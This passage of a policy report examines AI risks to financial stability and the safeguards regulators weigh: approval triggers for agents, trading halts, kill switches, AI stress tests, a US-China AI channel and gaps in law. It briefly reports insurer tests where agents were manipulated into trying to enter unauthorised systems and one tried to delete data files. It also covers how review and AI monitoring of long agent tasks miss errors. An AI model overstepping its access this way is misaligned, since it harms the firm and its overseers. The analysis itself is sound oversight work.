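Fallback plans can also interfere with each other. Suppose one supplier serves 60 per cent of banks, another serves 40 per cent, and every bank names the other supplier as its fallback. If the larger supplier fails, demand on the smaller one rises to two and a half times its normal level, and the smaller one fails too unless it has a lot of spare capacity. A bank that rehearsed the switch alone at a quiet time would not have discovered this problem, so the board's draft is useful in asking firms to consider joint exercises with their AI suppliers. Doing the work by hand avoids the problem, as long as the bank still employs people who know how.

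### Approval for an agent's riskier actions

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its twelve AI practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices for governing AI across a firm and eight for managing each use of it, and confirms that they are not binding standards. National regulators could turn them into rules.

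In the June draft, the board suggested requiring human approval, or two separate authorisations, for an agent's transactions above a certain value. Firms could also deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person must make each payment, and record every agent's transactions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version goes further, asking firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

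Approval triggers based on risk are better than a simple limit on the value of each payment. An agent that may pay up to £1 million without approval could send fifty payments of £900,000 and move £45 million before anyone looked, so a firm also needs a limit on the total. Limits on value would miss actions that cost nothing but could do great harm, such as warning other firms' agents that a bank is about to fail. A trigger can also go out of date. The board's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

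The evidence for these controls comes mostly from individual firms. DIGIT describes a large life insurer's tests, in which agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before they caused harm, which supports the case for testing. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank where an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud and staff approve each one. Staff approval suits this task because a new rule can wait an hour for review. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20 per cent in a year, although other measures may have helped.

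Human review works much less well for long tasks. The Asian Banker reports the board's warning that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and could go wrong at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A person who sees only the final proposal may miss the mistake. The board suggests that another AI agent could help monitor the steps, but that agent might have the same blind spots. The board also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. This is a reasonable response to people's habit of accepting wrong advice, but an inattentive reviewer could avoid investigation by rejecting a few harmless proposals each week.

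British rules make named senior managers responsible for what happens in their part of a financial firm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that such rules assume the managers know the risks and control the technology. But an AI agent chooses how to reach the goal its user sets. A bank may also never learn of weaknesses that the model's developer knows about, and the developer doesn't know how the bank will use the model. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation should also cover the companies that develop and adapt the AI, and that supervisors can no longer manage the risk by acting only after the fact. Microsoft, which paid for the research, would probably face more regulation under this proposal.

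### When a halt moves the selling elsewhere

American exchanges must stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. They used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though it took huge interventions by the Federal Reserve to end the panic. These cases and the five-second pause that helped to end the 2010 flash crash are reasonably good evidence that halts work within a market.

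A trading halt can worsen a fall in prices if traders expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when they fell 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour, and regulators abandoned the rule that night. Investors seem to have sold early because they feared they would be unable to sell later. AI traders could learn to do the same, and could sell much faster than people do.

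A halt in one market can also push selling into another. Suppose a group of funds must raise £2 billion by 3 pm to meet demands for collateral. They plan to sell £1 billion of shares and £1 billion of government bonds, and every £1 billion of bonds sold lowers the bond price by 1 per cent. Before they can sell anything, share prices fall to the limit that closes the stock exchange for the day. The funds still owe the money, so they sell £2 billion of bonds instead, and the bond price falls 2 per cent. Other funds have borrowed against their bonds on terms that force them to sell £500 million of bonds if the price falls by more than 1.5 per cent, so they sell too. The bond price ends up 2.5 per cent lower, when it would have fallen only 1 per cent without the halt.

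Closing the bond market as well would leave the funds with nothing they could sell, and they would miss their payments. Postponing the 3 pm deadline or letting the funds borrow from the central bank until the stock exchange reopened would help more. Regulators who halt trading therefore need to know which payments depend on that trading. A 15-minute halt would do much less harm, because the funds could wait until 2.30 pm.

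On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds that hold baskets of shares traded far below the value of those shares, partly because traders could not price a basket when some of its shares were not trading.

### Kill switches and deliberate delays

European trading firms must be able to cancel all their programs' orders at once. The American firm Knight Capital showed why in August 2012, when a faulty program cost it about $460 million in 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. A kill switch within one firm is cheap and fairly safe if somebody knows when to use it.

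Euronext reports that in June 2026 Breeden said the Bank of England was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused trouble. No regulator appears to have introduced one specifically for AI. A market-wide switch would be harder to design than a switch at one firm, because AI traders also buy. Suppose traders are trying to sell 100,000 shares a minute and buy 80,000, with AI systems placing orders for 50,000 of the sales and 60,000 of the purchases. Switching off all the AI would leave 50,000 shares for sale and buyers for only 20,000. The excess of shares for sale would grow from 20,000 to 30,000, and prices would probably fall faster. Stopping only the faulty systems would avoid this, but regulators would have to identify them within seconds.

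Outside financial markets, switching off an AI system may be more dangerous than leaving it running. An exchange can close for an hour, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. A grid operator that switches off its AI needs simpler software or trained engineers to take over immediately. The Financial Stability Board's draft allows for this by including a gradual return to human operation in its definition of a kill switch.

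A deliberate delay slows decisions without stopping them. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), which removes some of the fastest traders' advantage but gives people no time to think. To help in a bank run, a delay would have to last hours. For example, a bank could hold all large transfers by agents until the next morning, which would give it the night to raise cash, but its customers could no longer pay a large bill immediately.

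Such a delay should probably apply all the time. In 2014 American regulators decided to let some money market funds, which companies use much like bank accounts, block withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. In March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw from funds approaching that limit, and in 2023 the regulators removed the rule. An AI agent checking that figure every second would withdraw even sooner.

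Basic services must keep running even if other safeguards fail. According to Euronext, the Bank of England is also considering "enhanced recovery", which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption. That would help after a fault at one bank, but not if the rescuing bank used the same failed supplier.

### Stress tests for AI

Regulators regularly test how banks would cope with a deep recession. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for similar tests of AI and accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank of England rejected the criticism and said in a letter published in April that it was already running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the Bank is working with the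 Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features make agents herd. This work is experimental and does not include a test that banks must pass.

British firms can also rehearse crisis scenarios from a shared library that regulators and the industry maintain. In 2026 the library added a scenario in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create fake staff accounts, and steal data and money. This is a good test of one firm's security, but it doesn't show what happens when many firms' own AI systems respond to the same event and then to each other.

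To find out how the systems would act together in a crisis, a regulator would have to present the same crisis to all of them, work out how their combined actions would change prices, and then get each system's next decision, perhaps for dozens of rounds. Rare faults would still be hard to find. If a fault appears in a share f of situations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A regulator would therefore need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 situations, and might have to repeat the tests whenever a firm changed its model or instructions.

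Regulators also lack basic information. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the weaknesses that AI creates, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). Regulators cannot easily test a market's AI systems together without knowing who uses which ones.

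### Nuclear weapons and the US-China channel

The statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither government appears to have renounced it. It includes no inspections, which would be very difficult to carry out. Satellite images show missile silos but not the software a command uses, and an army could change that software an hour after the inspectors left.

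The statement is also narrow, because it reserves only the decision to launch for people. Both countries could comply with it while AI interpreted their radar signals, raised alert levels and controlled conventional weapons. A president who had six minutes to respond to an AI's warning would still formally make the decision. The statement is useful because it makes fully automated retaliation harder to justify, but it would not have prevented any step in the invented story.

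On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. China confirmed an AI dialogue the next day under a different name, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. There appears to be no public account of that exchange, of any use of the channel, or of who would answer it at night. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems.

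A hotline between rival governments could help them explain accidents involving military AI. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, the United States used its direct line to Moscow to explain that the aircraft it was sending were going to the ship and not to the war nearby. A government could similarly explain that a drone had malfunctioned, but this would work only if the other side answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also falsely blame a deliberate attack on its AI, so its explanation would be more convincing if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to share. Even then, a hotline would be too slow for a clash that lasted seconds.

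### What the law leaves out

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI, but it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments insisted on keeping decisions about such systems for themselves. A company that sells the same model to a bank and an army has to follow the act only for the sale to the bank.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, such as human oversight and risk management, on "high-risk" uses. These include scoring people's creditworthiness and controlling safety equipment in the electricity supply, but not trading shares or managing a bank's cash. A system that refuses someone a small loan therefore faces stricter rules under the act than one that sells billions of euros of bonds, although financial regulators have separate rules for trading programs. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, most of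 which were due to apply that August, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules. Separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Some states go further. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These measures deal with the companies that develop AI and barely address how a bank's system and a grid operator's might affect each other.

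Some bodies already look at finance, energy and defence together. The American cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates the protection of sixteen sectors, including banks, power companies and arms manufacturers, and national security councils can consider all three. Since 2020, large American banks and energy companies have also shared a non-profit organisation, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which studies threats to both industries. But none of these bodies appears to have the task of monitoring how AI systems in banks, grids and military commands affect one another, or the data and legal power to do it. CISA mostly advises and does not oversee military commands, and the Financial Stability Board covers only finance.

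A new regulator would take years to set up, and armed forces would probably refuse to share much information with it. A joint exercise would be a cheaper start. NERC runs a large exercise for North American grids every two years, and other industries have taken part. The organisers could add a scenario in which AI systems at a bank and a grid operator respond to the same false report. They could also invite officers from a military warning centre to say how they would interpret the situation.

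### The case against heavier rules

Rules cost small firms proportionally more than large ones. If an AI rule costs every bank £3 million a year, it takes 6 per cent of profits at a bank that earns £50 million and 0.06 per cent at one that earns £5 billion. The small bank may then give up its own system and rent one from a large supplier that has already paid to comply. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that when the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology companies by 15 per cent, and the market among those companies became 17 per cent more concentrated. A rule meant to reduce dependence on a few AI suppliers could increase it in the same way.

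Human approval can also slow defence. If a criminal's AI discovers a flaw in a bank's software at 9 pm, and the bank's AI could repair it in ten minutes but must wait for a manager's approval at 9 am, the bank is exposed for twelve hours. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Stability Board warned that firms that do not adopt AI may become worse at detecting cyber threats. Such delays are a strong objection to requiring approval for every action, but automatic repairs are also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. A bank can reduce both risks by letting its AI repair one computer in a hundred immediately and the rest an hour later if nothing breaks.

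Some safeguards would create new central points of failure. A criminal who could trigger a market-wide kill switch could close the market without hacking any banks. A complete register of which firms depend on which AI systems would help a supervisor find dangerous links, but it would be just as useful to an attacker who stole it. If regulators approved only a few models as safe, banks would have a reason to choose the same ones. Designating a supplier as critical might also make it look safer than its rivals, although the British government says firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

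These objections are most convincing against a single off switch, a short list of approved models, or a person approving every step. They are much weaker against requiring firms to jointly rehearse changing suppliers, or asking them to report which models they use for important decisions. British and European regulators already collect similar information about cloud contracts, and supervisors could store the reports in separate parts so that no single theft would reveal everything.
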